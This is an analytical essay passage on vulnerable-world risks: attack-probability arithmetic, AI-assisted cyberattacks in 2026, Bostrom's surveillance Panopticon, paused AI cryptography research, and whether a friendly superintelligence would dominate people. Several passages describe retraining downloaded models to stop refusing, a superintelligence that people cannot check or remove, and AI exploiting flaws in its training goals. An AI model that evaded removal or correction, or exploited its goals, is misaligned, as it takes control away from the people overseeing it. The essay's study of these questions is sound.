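At a q of 1 in 10,000, almost all of the 8,000 fail in any given year, yet at least one is more likely than not to succeed. Keeping the yearly risk of an attack below 1 per cent requires a q below about 1 in 800,000. Even a 1 per cent yearly risk is too high for a lasting peace, because it gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one attack in a century.

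The number of willing attackers matters as much as their chance of success, because the risk depends on the product of the two. The figure of one in a million is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the true figure were one in a billion, there would be eight willing attackers, and a q of 1 in 10,000 would produce a yearly risk of only 0.08 per cent. It doesn't matter much whether the 8,000 are equally capable. Eighty skilled people with a 1 in 100 chance each, plus 7,920 with no chance, would also produce an average of 0.8 attacks a year.

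The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose that nobody can make the weapon in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth a leaked recipe raises q to 1 in 1,000. The average q over time is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a year without an attack rises from 45 to 90 per cent, while the bad years average eight attacks each. Imitation could have a similar effect, since Bostrom expects one attack to make attacking a more prominent option for others.

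The formula counts attacks regardless of how many people each one kills. If each attack killed a million people, it would take 1,200 attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent by deaths alone. At 0.8 attacks a year, that would take about 1,500 years, although the world economy might collapse much sooner. If each attack could kill billions, one would be enough. Two weapons could therefore have the same q, while a society needed extreme measures against only one.

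How long the danger lasts also matters. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when someone discovers an easy method of destruction and closing when protection becomes affordable. If q is 1 in 100,000, a society has a 67 per cent chance of getting through five vulnerable years without an attack, but only about a 2 per cent chance of getting through fifty.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers, for example by making people kinder or treating mental illness, would reduce the overall risk of devastation from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. In the formula, this halves the average number of attacks, but the overall risk falls much less because nobody knows in advance how destructive the weapons will be. If one user could end civilisation, 4,000 potential users are hardly better than 8,000, and if it would take millions, society was already safe. Halving helps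 only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000.

His estimate treats each tenfold range as equally likely. Halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of a tenfold step. If the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere across four tenfold steps, the chance that halving changes the outcome is 0.3 divided by 4, or about 7.5 per cent. Huemer gives a simpler version of the point in reply to a reader who suggested better moral education. He says that culture already makes murder rare by training people not to do it, but not rare enough if 8 billion people can each destroy everyone.

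### What superintelligent AI could change

An attacker has to decide to act, obtain a workable design, carry out the work and avoid being stopped. If a willing person has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each stage in a given year, q is 1 in 10,000. If an AI system then explains the design and does much of the work, raising the chance of success at each of those two stages to 1 in 2, q rises to 1 in 400, and the 8,000 people carry out an average of 20 attacks a year.

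The police would have to become far better to make up for this. To keep the yearly risk at 1 per cent before the change, they could let through no more than about 1 in 800 of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, compared with only about 1 in 20,000 afterwards. These numbers are invented, but they show why even partial help to attackers can be serious, since small improvements at several stages multiply.

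Labour may matter as much as expertise. In Bostrom's example of a germ that kills billions, five people need a year to carry out the attack, so a would-be killer must find four others who will neither refuse nor go to the police. AI agents that could do the work of those four would remove one of the best chances of discovering the plot. A superintelligence might also find a recipe for ruin that no human team would have found, which would change the damage per attack as well as q.

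An attacker may have enough knowledge and labour but lack the materials. A perfect description of an atomic bomb is of little use to someone without plutonium or enriched uranium. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that individuals would not need their own machines, and that laboratories could screen staff who handle dangerous techniques. Such controls could keep q low even if everyone had an expert adviser. They fail against a weapon that needs only common materials, such as glass, metal and batteries, and a superintelligence might find ways to replace a controlled material with a common one.

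AI could also lower q by refusing dangerous requests or detecting suspicious ones, but only while someone responsible controls the system. A company that runs a model on its own computers can close a user's account and repair a safeguard that fails. It can do neither for a version whose weights it has published. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who downloads them can copy the model, run it in private and retrain it to stop refusing. A government could later ban the model but could not find every copy, so publication, like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn, cannot be undone.

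Hardware still limits who can use a downloaded model. If a superintelligence needed a large data centre, data centre owners could watch for misuse even after the model was published. This protection would weaken as chips improved and models needed fewer of them. Safeguards on hosted models may therefore only delay misuse until a downloadable model with the same abilities appears.

Publishing weights also helps defenders, which is part of Naam's case for broad access. A 2025 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that capable open-source models probably make it easier to build AI tools for both cyber defence and attack. The important question is which side can use the help faster. Some evidence on this came from computer networks in the autumn of 2026.

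### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Security teams test their own systems by trying to break into them. During 2026, developers released free tools, including ARTEX and Cairn, in which AI agents do this with little supervision. Criminals quickly adopted them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers often combine such tools with open models or with access from illegal resellers. It also reports that the security company Infrawatch had tracked 10,848 services running such tools on 8,105 host machines.

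The NCSC said in November that it had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The incidents disabled some services and breached some systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers could work faster and more persistently at low cost, though the vulnerabilities were not new. The FBI said ARTEX could take an attacker from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* reports.

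Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* reports that companies notified Japan's privacy regulator of 830 data breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. The total from April to mid-October was 2,094, above the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year. The article says that many of these attacks are thought to have used AI, but investigators have not established how many.

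AI also seems to have lowered the skill attackers need. In The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, South Korean president Lee Jae Myung warns that amateurs can now breach systems with ease. Experts the newspaper interviewed thought most of the attackers wanted money. Others may be working for states. On 5 December the FBI warned that since at least October, hackers had been using AI to carry out several stages of an intrusion with limited human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* adds that officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China of recent intrusions into US government systems, an accusation China rejects.

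These events support Huemer's claim that technology becomes more efficient in the hands of attackers. They also weaken Hanson's objection a little, because he listed hacking among the harms with no demonstrated trend. But the Japanese series covers less than seven months and counts incidents, so it cannot show that each attacker does more damage. It also does not measure the people who matter most in the calculation. Thieves who steal records to sell differ from those people because they can be deterred and want their customers and victims to stay alive.

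The attacks also succeeded for ordinary reasons. The NCSC listed default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems among the weaknesses that the new tools exploit. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency as saying that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the agency's annual review, published earlier that month, found that AI had not enabled a new class of attack in any of the real attacks it examined. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

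So AI had increased the number of attempts, but defenders could still greatly reduce each attempt's chance of success without monitoring the whole population. That is encouraging for computer security in 2026. It is less encouraging for a future in which AI finds weaknesses that nobody knew about, and we can infer little from it about biology, where people cannot protect themselves from a new disease by changing a password or installing an update.

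### Whether attackers have the advantage

A technology is offence-dominant if attacking with it is much cheaper or easier than defending against it. Huemer thinks this is usually the case, because destroying things is easier than protecting them. He gives the example of Soviet plans for missile defence during the Cold War. The US defence secretary Robert McNamara said the Americans would respond by building more missiles, since a missile cost less than the means to shoot it down. The Soviets gave up the idea.

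Defenders may also have less freedom to act than attackers. An attacker can let an AI agent try thousands of things on someone else's network without caring what breaks, but a hospital that gave an agent the same freedom might shut down its own equipment. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon calls this an "inconvenient truth" and warns that automated defence might struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks unless defenders approach the problem differently.

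Attackers can still lose when attacking costs less than defending, because there are so few of them. Suppose that 8,000 attackers spend $10,000 each, or $80 million in total, and that protecting everyone from them costs $10 per person. The defence costs $80 billion, which is a thousand times as much but less than 0.1 per cent of the world economy. Rich societies can afford very inefficient defences, provided that a defence exists and reaches people in time.

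Some defenders of rapid technological progress argue that a defense will usually exist. Vaccines and better masks could protect people from an engineered disease, and each dangerous invention might have some antidote. They think slowing technology down is a mistake, because faster progress would bring the antidotes sooner and shorten the dangerous periods. They add that a government powerful enough to control technology might also suppress the antidotes or develop the weapons itself.

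The weakness in this argument is that a protection takes time to deploy after it is invented. An attacker needs to use a germ only once, in one place, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so discovering both on the same day would not make anyone safe. Faster progress also brings dangerous inventions sooner. Because the order in which technologies arrive matters, Bostrom favours speeding up protective ones and slowing down dangerous ones. He doubts that this would be enough if protection turned out to be much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers kept the advantage permanently.

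In that case, someone would have to stop attackers before they acted. Bostrom's example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that watches them. Nielsen thinks it is far from clear that any benefit would justify this, and suspects that there are other solutions. Huemer dislikes the idea too. He considered controls on particular technologies, defences against them, and constant monitoring of everyone, especially government officials, and then asked his readers to suggest something better.

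## What preventing every attack would cost in freedom

Catching every would-be mass killer in advance would take an extreme form of preventive policing, which means watching for preparations for a crime and intervening before it happens. Police already do some of this, for example when they arrest people plotting a bombing, but nobody expects them to find every plot. Bostrom has described in unusual detail what finding nearly all of them might involve.

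### The High-tech Panopticon

A panopticon is a prison whose guards can see any inmate at any moment. In Bostrom's version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and audio to the cloud. AI software uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to work out in real time what the wearer is doing.

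If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night. A "freedom officer" reviews the video and sound and decides what to do. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police may arrest the few people who refuse to stop after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, as in most buildings and vehicles.

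The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. AI systems and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system could save money at that price by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes, which would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. Encryption wouldn't prevent the monitoring, because the tag would capture whatever people typed and read on their screens.

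Bostrom presents this as an illustration of what might be needed and does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. He acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. It could also make people so guarded that they voice only safe opinions. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city.

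Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work, because the system would take many years to build, and someone could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow that leaves governments only hours or days to react. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and using little of its power until an emergency. He concedes that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. He thinks the risk might be worth taking, partly because building the system carefully in calm times could forestall a more reckless project during a panic.

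### Surveillance without enough people to watch

Until recently, the main practical limit on surveillance was the number of people needed to do it. A week has 168 hours and an officer works about 40 of them, so watching one person continuously takes just over four officers. Even if each officer could follow 50 people at once, watching everyone on Earth would take about 670 million officers, or one person in twelve. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, went further than almost any other force, with roughly 90,000 employees and 180,000 informers for some 16 million people, but it still could not listen to most conversations.

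AI removes this limit because software can do the watching and reading, and people need to look only at what it selects. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) lists the features that make AI politically different from earlier surveillance technology, including the ability to process enormous amounts of data in real time and to make decisions without a human. It reports that China's Sharp Eyes programme connects more than 200 million AI-enabled cameras.

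Governments already use AI for preventive policing. In Xinjiang, Chinese authorities have used a platform that combines data from cameras, wireless networks and police checkpoints and flags people as risky based on patterns in their behaviour. Barez and colleagues write that the authorities used it to suppress dissent, which is very different from the narrow purpose Bostrom has in mind.

Democracies have widened their surveillance too. Thomas, a researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces the growth of American surveillance from the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks of 2001, to the use of AI to check visa applicants' social media posts for extreme rhetoric. Barez and colleagues describe a Dutch system that scored people for the risk of welfare fraud and an American one that scored air travellers. They say that discriminatory features in such systems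 went unnoticed for years. In London the police used live facial recognition at protests, and courts reviewed such deployments only months later.

AI surveillance encourages this widening because it makes new targets easy to add. When the FBI moved agents to counterterrorism after 2001, it had fewer left for other crimes, which made the tradeoff obvious. But a government that already records everyone can search the same recordings for tax evasion or insults to the president with little extra work, so only law and politics keep the system to its original purpose.

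### False alarms

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose that in a year a detector flags 99 per cent of Bostrom's 8,000 would-be mass killers and only 0.1 per cent of the rest of the world's 8 billion people. Because innocent people outnumber plotters by a million to one, it finds 7,920 plotters but also flags about 8 million innocent people, and only about one flag in a thousand is right.

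A second review would remove most of these mistakes. Suppose an officer reviews each flagged case and keeps 95 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of the innocent under suspicion. Another review with the same accuracy would remove most of the remaining errors. But each review also lets some plotters go. The last column of the table shows the chance of at least one successful attack in a year if each missed plotter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying one out.

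| Stage | Plotters still under suspicion | Innocent people still under suspicion | Share of suspects who are plotters | Plotters missed | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | – | 8,000 | 55% |
| Detector alone | 7,920 | 8,000,000 | 0.1% | 80 | 0.8% |
| After a second review | 7,524 | 80,000 | 9% | 476 | 5% |
| After a third review | 7,148 | 800 | 90% | 852 | 8% |

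The reviews that protect innocent people therefore make an attack about ten times as likely. If courts had to be 90 per cent sure before jailing anyone, society would face an 8 per cent risk of a catastrophe every year. A superintelligent detector could improve every row, since it might miss far fewer plotters and raise far fewer false alarms. But AI could also help the plotters. If it raised each missed plotter's chance of success to 1 in 400, the detector alone would leave an 18 per cent yearly risk, even if the police acted on all 8 million false alarms.

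Two assumptions make the table's results look better than a real system's would. The first is that the reviews are independent, but the officer sees the same video as the software, so a film-maker building a prop bomb might look guilty to both. The second is that each person is counted only once a year. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, the average innocent person would set off an alarm about every three years. The monitoring stations would receive 8 million false alarms a day. If each took half an hour to review, the stations would need 500,000 officers working eight hours every day.

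Bostrom suggests that citizens could do some of the reviewing. The software would send an anonymised clip to 100 people chosen at random, and the authorities would see it only if at least ten of them voted to investigate. If each viewer had a 5 per cent chance of voting to investigate an innocent clip, about 3 per cent of innocent clips would reach the authorities, but at 10 per cent, more than half would. With 8 million false alarms a year, citizens would also have to watch clips 800 million times, and many of the clips would have been recorded in strangers' homes.

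People's tolerance for mistakes would depend on what they had been through. Bostrom expects that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. For 8,000 plotters, that means 800,000 innocent prisoners. The detector alone would catch ten times as many innocent people per plotter, but adding a second review would reduce the number to about eleven per plotter.

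The number of innocent people imprisoned for each attack prevented also depends on how likely the plotters were to succeed. If anyone who tried to destroy a city would succeed, as in Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons, a hundred innocent people would go to prison for each city saved. If each plotter had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a million would go to prison for each attack prevented. The same policy could look tragic but defensible in the first case and monstrous in the second, and a frightened public might not know which case it was in.

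Bostrom mentions milder responses, such as barring people under weak suspicion from obtaining the necessary equipment, or making only those on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. Someone wrongly suspected would then lose access to a laboratory, or some of their privacy, instead of their liberty. Both measures would miss a plotter whom nobody suspected.

*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the belief that advanced surveillance can bring perfect security the "Minority Report Fallacy". It points out that mass surveillance failed to prevent terrorist attacks from Boston to Paris, and it recommends early warning systems and backups for vital infrastructure instead. These failures are weak evidence about the Panopticon, which would watch people far more closely, and a list of successful attacks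 leaves out any that surveillance stopped. The essay is more convincing about the need for surveillance to be perfect if a weapon could kill billions. A society can survive many failures like the Boston bombing, and its police can learn from each one, but even one failure to stop such a weapon would be too many, and there would be no earlier attacks to learn from.

### How people behave when they are watched

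Surveillance can also affect people whom no detector ever flags. Thomas draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that prisoners in a panopticon cannot tell when someone is watching, so they must always act as though someone is. The guards therefore hardly need to use force. Thomas thinks this kind of control may be worse than open coercion, because it discourages people from seeing themselves as entitled to freedom.

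The legal scholar Jonathon Penney tested part of this idea with a natural experiment in *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after the disclosures, over 32 months. Views fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. He did not find the same pattern in less sensitive articles.

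Reading an encyclopedia is legal and nobody had threatened the readers, so the most likely explanation is that some people were afraid of looking suspicious. But the study measured page views, so it cannot show who stayed away or why. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, in which case part of the drop was a return to normal.

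Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch looked for much longer-lasting effects in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). The Stasi had more informers per person in some parts of East Germany than in others. Places with many informers might have differed in other ways too, so the researchers compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the borders between Stasi districts. After German reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed.

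This is evidence against Bostrom's hope that surveillance could create a climate of trust, but the Stasi's informers, unlike his Panopticon, were often colleagues, neighbours or friends, so East Germans had good reason to distrust the people around them. An AI monitor would not give people that reason, and might even let strangers deal with each other more confidently. The Stasi also used what it learned to ruin careers and imprison critics, and the study cannot separate the effect of being watched from the effect of those punishments. Penney's readers, by contrast, changed their behaviour although few can have expected punishment.

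### Limits on research

The Panopticon would watch for people who use dangerous knowledge. A government can also try to keep people from acquiring that knowledge, which restricts a different group. Bostrom notes that a 1951 American law lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. US agencies also tried and failed to stop people from publishing and using strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

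A similar dispute arose in 2026 over AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the attack made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break, and HAWK's developers withdrew it from the American standards process the next day. Publication did little harm, because no working system depended on HAWK, and it kept a weak method from becoming a standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was just choosing its new ones.

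The companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, privately told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

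HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the NSA asked the two companies to do AI cryptography research only in tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency. The article also quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the NCSC, who confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. But they wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that this appeared to confirm that their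 tests were continuing. A day after the statement, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

The statement cites *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser distinguishes caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She favours giving people time to repair a system before its weaknesses become public, but argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research in which experts attacked each other's work. She also argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though distrust of encryption would harm many people besides her.

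Her argument works well for cryptography because defenders had other standards to switch to. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the new post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses they found, and they planned to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027. Finding the weaknesses early gave everyone more time to switch. The case for continuing research into how to make a virus more contagious, for example, would be much weaker if no vaccine were ready.

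Even in cryptography, a pause can be useful when others will eventually make the same discovery. Bostrom argues that a researcher's work usually affects when a discovery arrives, and that even a month's delay can matter if the danger lasts until a defence is ready. A six-month pause could have covered much of the time the companies needed to replace their own systems, but only if no rival made the discovery in the meantime. Outsiders could not judge whether one would, because the relevant facts were secret.

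Secrecy also caused problems. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger thezvi describes how speculation spread in late November, before Anthropic published theoretical papers on a separate set of results. One person who had been briefed posted a paper's scrambled title, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning. One critic said weeks of secrecy had caused unnecessary panic over harmless results. A group of more than 20 cryptographers urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. These details would help people decide which systems to trust, and much of this information is of little use to an attacker.

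### The cost to each kind of freedom

The Panopticon would interfere little with a law-abiding person, because a camera stops nobody from doing anything. People would have to wear the tag and sometimes explain themselves to an officer. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a year, someone who lived to 80 would have about an 8 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm. The self-censorship that Penney's study suggests is harder to classify. Nobody blocked the readers, but for any who wanted to read and did not dare, the result was the same as a mild ban.

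The loss of non-domination would be far larger. Whoever controlled the recordings could find something embarrassing or illegal in almost anyone's life and choose when to use it. Supervisors watching the officers would help only if they answered to someone other than the people giving the officers orders. Bostrom hopes that a system could release only the information an investigator legitimately needs, and only with several independent parties' permission. Such a system would greatly reduce any one controller's power if it worked, but he leaves open how likely it is to work in practice.

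Outsiders might also gain power over people. Thomas doubts that there is a real trade-off between freedom and security, because people who lose their privacy become less secure against anyone who can exploit sensitive information about them. The Panopticon would create the most valuable collection of such information in history. It would rely on encryption to protect this information, and in 2026 AI found weaknesses in encryption that people had trusted for years.

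People could choose the Panopticon by a fair vote, but the surveillance might make later votes less free. An opposition has to organise before it can win an election, often without the government listening to its plans. The right to repeal the system would be of little use if the people running it could watch every repeal effort from the first conversation.

Under the research request of 2026, by comparison, only a few teams at a few companies stood to lose any non-interference directly. But the request harmed self-government more than that suggests, because citizens could not object to rules they had not heard of, however sensible those rules may have been. The talks between the government and the companies stayed secret for months, and VandeHei reports that the NSA had also privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. His article likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory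 regime.

Defenders of the Panopticon can reply that violent people already deprive many others of freedom. Bostrom thinks that less crime could also reduce the need for harsh punishment, and that greater trust could make new kinds of social life possible. Someone afraid to walk home after dark would gain non-interference. A woman whose husband beats her would gain non-domination too, since her tag would record the abuse and he could not switch it off. People who live with gangs or violent relatives might reasonably think that those who worry most about surveillance already feel safe.

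These gains are real, but most do not require watching everyone. The violent husband could wear a tag while his wife and neighbours did not, much as some offenders already wear ankle tags instead of going to prison. This works because his wife can identify him as the threat. Nobody knows in advance who will try to kill millions, so the case for tagging everyone rests almost entirely on preventing mass killing rather than ordinary crime.

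## Whether people can be free under a benevolent superintelligence

Much of the danger in Bostrom's Panopticon comes from the people who would run it, since they could use the recordings for blackmail or to stay in power. One way to remove that danger would be to put a guardian in charge instead, a superintelligent AI that keeps the peace and that people cannot overrule. If the guardian were reliably kind, nobody would need to fear blackmail. Philosophers disagree about whether the people it protected would be free.

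### The case for a guardian

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues for a guardian by ruling out the alternatives. Technologies with both peaceful and violent uses are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars think states should respond by becoming a little "less liberal" and adopting mass surveillance. Torres objects that the spread of this power also weakens states' ability to enforce the law. For example, a government might see a plot on camera but be unable to stop it because the plotters had disabled its police network. Torres concludes that the only plausible solution, as far as we can tell now, is a "supersingleton", a single world authority run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract.

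This argument is close to Hobbes's, with a better sovereign. Locke warned that an absolute ruler would be as dangerous as a lion, but Torres's ruler is meant to be friendly. It might also punish far fewer innocent people than a human police force. If it could stop an attack at the last moment, it could wait until the plotter's intentions were beyond doubt, and then disable the weapon instead of jailing a hundred suspects.

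The contract is the weak part of the proposal. A contract protects people only if someone can enforce it, and by definition nobody could enforce this one against the guardian, so it would be only a promise. The case for a guardian also fails if a less drastic measure, such as better defences or controls on dangerous materials, is enough.

Torres treats the argument as a reason to prioritize making superintelligence good for people. Current methods are far from guaranteeing that. Rost (2026) reports in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that researchers can identify individual features inside a working model but cannot yet explain its decisions, and that a capable enough system can exploit flaws in the goals people train it on.

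Even a superintelligent AI that turned out as its designers hoped might take away a good deal of freedom. Price and Vold point out that people often ignore the suffering of strangers. If a community taught its AI that some suffering doesn't matter, even the members of that community could not safely trust it. The AI therefore has to be morally better than its builders. They would struggle to specify its aims because they are confused about their own ideals and disagree with one another. If they succeed, the AI may discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group, until everyone lives in a "well-curated moral zoo".

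Price and Vold give a modest example of the second difficulty. An AI might allocate a health service's resources more fairly and efficiently than people do, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. Many patients would accept that. It is harder to accept a machine that settles questions on which people reasonably disagree. Nearly everyone condemns mass murder, so a guardian could prevent it without taking sides on much else. A guardian limited to such duties would leave people far more freedom, but it would still have the power to go further whenever it chose.

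### The kindly master

For Pettit, that power is enough to make people unfree. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes his 1997 definition, under which one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Because domination is a capacity, an agent can dominate someone without doing anything, as a kindly master does when he leaves his slave alone. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, gives the modern example of an employee whose boss can fire anyone at will. Berlin pictured a free choice as one in which every door is open, and Pettit adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who could shut one.

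Interference includes removing an option, penalising it and misleading someone about it. If people wanted to attend a protest, a guardian could interfere by stopping the trains, fining everyone who went or falsely telling them that the organisers had cancelled it. "Arbitrary" here means unchecked, and Pettit (2026) warns in *Domination and Subordination* against reading it as a moral judgement on the interference itself. An agent has arbitrary power over people if it can interfere or not as it pleases, with nothing to force it to respect their interests as they see them. An unchecked guardian would therefore have arbitrary power even if it always made the right decision.

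Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, such as speech, religion, association, movement and choice of work, and doesn't treat every unchecked power as a serious loss. He judges whether people have enough protection in these liberties by an "eyeball test", which they pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel, so a timid citizen with secure rights passes and a slave too proud to be afraid fails. An agent can also dominate people who don't know about its power, so a guardian could not restore anyone's freedom by staying hidden.

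### Why a friendly AI would still be a master

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers took control, they might keep us as pets "if we're lucky". In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) quotes the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who liked the idea and said "We want to be the family pet". Sparrow argues in six steps that even the pets of kind owners are enslaved.

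1. An agent dominates people if it has the capacity to interfere in their choices on an arbitrary basis.
2. That capacity is arbitrary unless people can contest what the agent does and, in the end, check or remove it.
3. People could not check or remove a superintelligence, because it would use its greater intelligence to defeat them.
4. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people.
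5. People under domination are not free, and we should want to be free.
6. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow takes step 3 from other writers on superintelligence and calls it an article of faith among them. His conclusion therefore doesn't apply to an AI that people could remove. He thinks any superintelligence they couldn't remove would plainly fail the eyeball test. People would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

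Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only when this served people's interests. A free person's ability to act must be resilient, meaning that it doesn't disappear as soon as someone more powerful decides it should. This requirement holds even if the AI understands people's interests better than they do. In a passage Luck quotes, Pettit says that someone dominates you if he imposes his own view of your interests and discounts yours as inferior.

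Suppose the AI asks people what they want and carries it out, acting as their executive while they legislate. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but thinks that power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to give citizens reasons they accept, and if it fails, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. An AI could hold a referendum on every decision and still ignore the results. People would have a voice but not contestability, the power to challenge a decision and get it changed.

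The remaining way to keep people free would be to build an AI that cannot want to harm them. Sparrow distinguishes this from an AI that merely never will want to. The second kind could still harm people if it did want to, so they would still depend on its will. He accepts that the first kind would preserve freedom, but doubts that anyone could build it. He also questions whether something with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent, and worries that its fixed idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

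His worry about agency is the weakest of these. Luck points out that most people are agents even though they cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun. And if the machine were not an agent, it could no more dominate people than a wall can. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, suggests in passing that machines might one day protect people without intending to, which no human protector can do. He also notes that Pettit accepts an inner limit on an agent's will if it is disabling, like a phobia. A guardian with an unbreakable aversion to doing anything except stopping mass murder might therefore pass Pettit's test.

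Sparrow's worry about fixed goals is much more serious. A guardian that could never let anyone grow a dangerous virus might block the research needed to end a natural epidemic, and nobody could correct it. This would be lock-in, where people can no longer change the values that govern them, and the engineers who chose those values would have ruled every later generation.

### Would God dominate us?

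Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence might dominate people and asks whether this would be so bad. He tests this by replacing the AI in Sparrow's argument with God. God might be benevolent, listen to people and be incapable of wanting evil, but nobody could check or remove God. If Sparrow is right, it seems that we should also want God not to exist.

The comparison doesn't depend on any particular religion. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being, whose goodness follows from its knowledge and freedom. This God need never have intervened in the world. Luck aims the argument at anyone who would like such a being to exist, even if they think it doesn't.

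Those people must reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by endless luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In another, the AI stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though its AI dominates people. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", which means as free as possible while something can still interfere for the right reasons.

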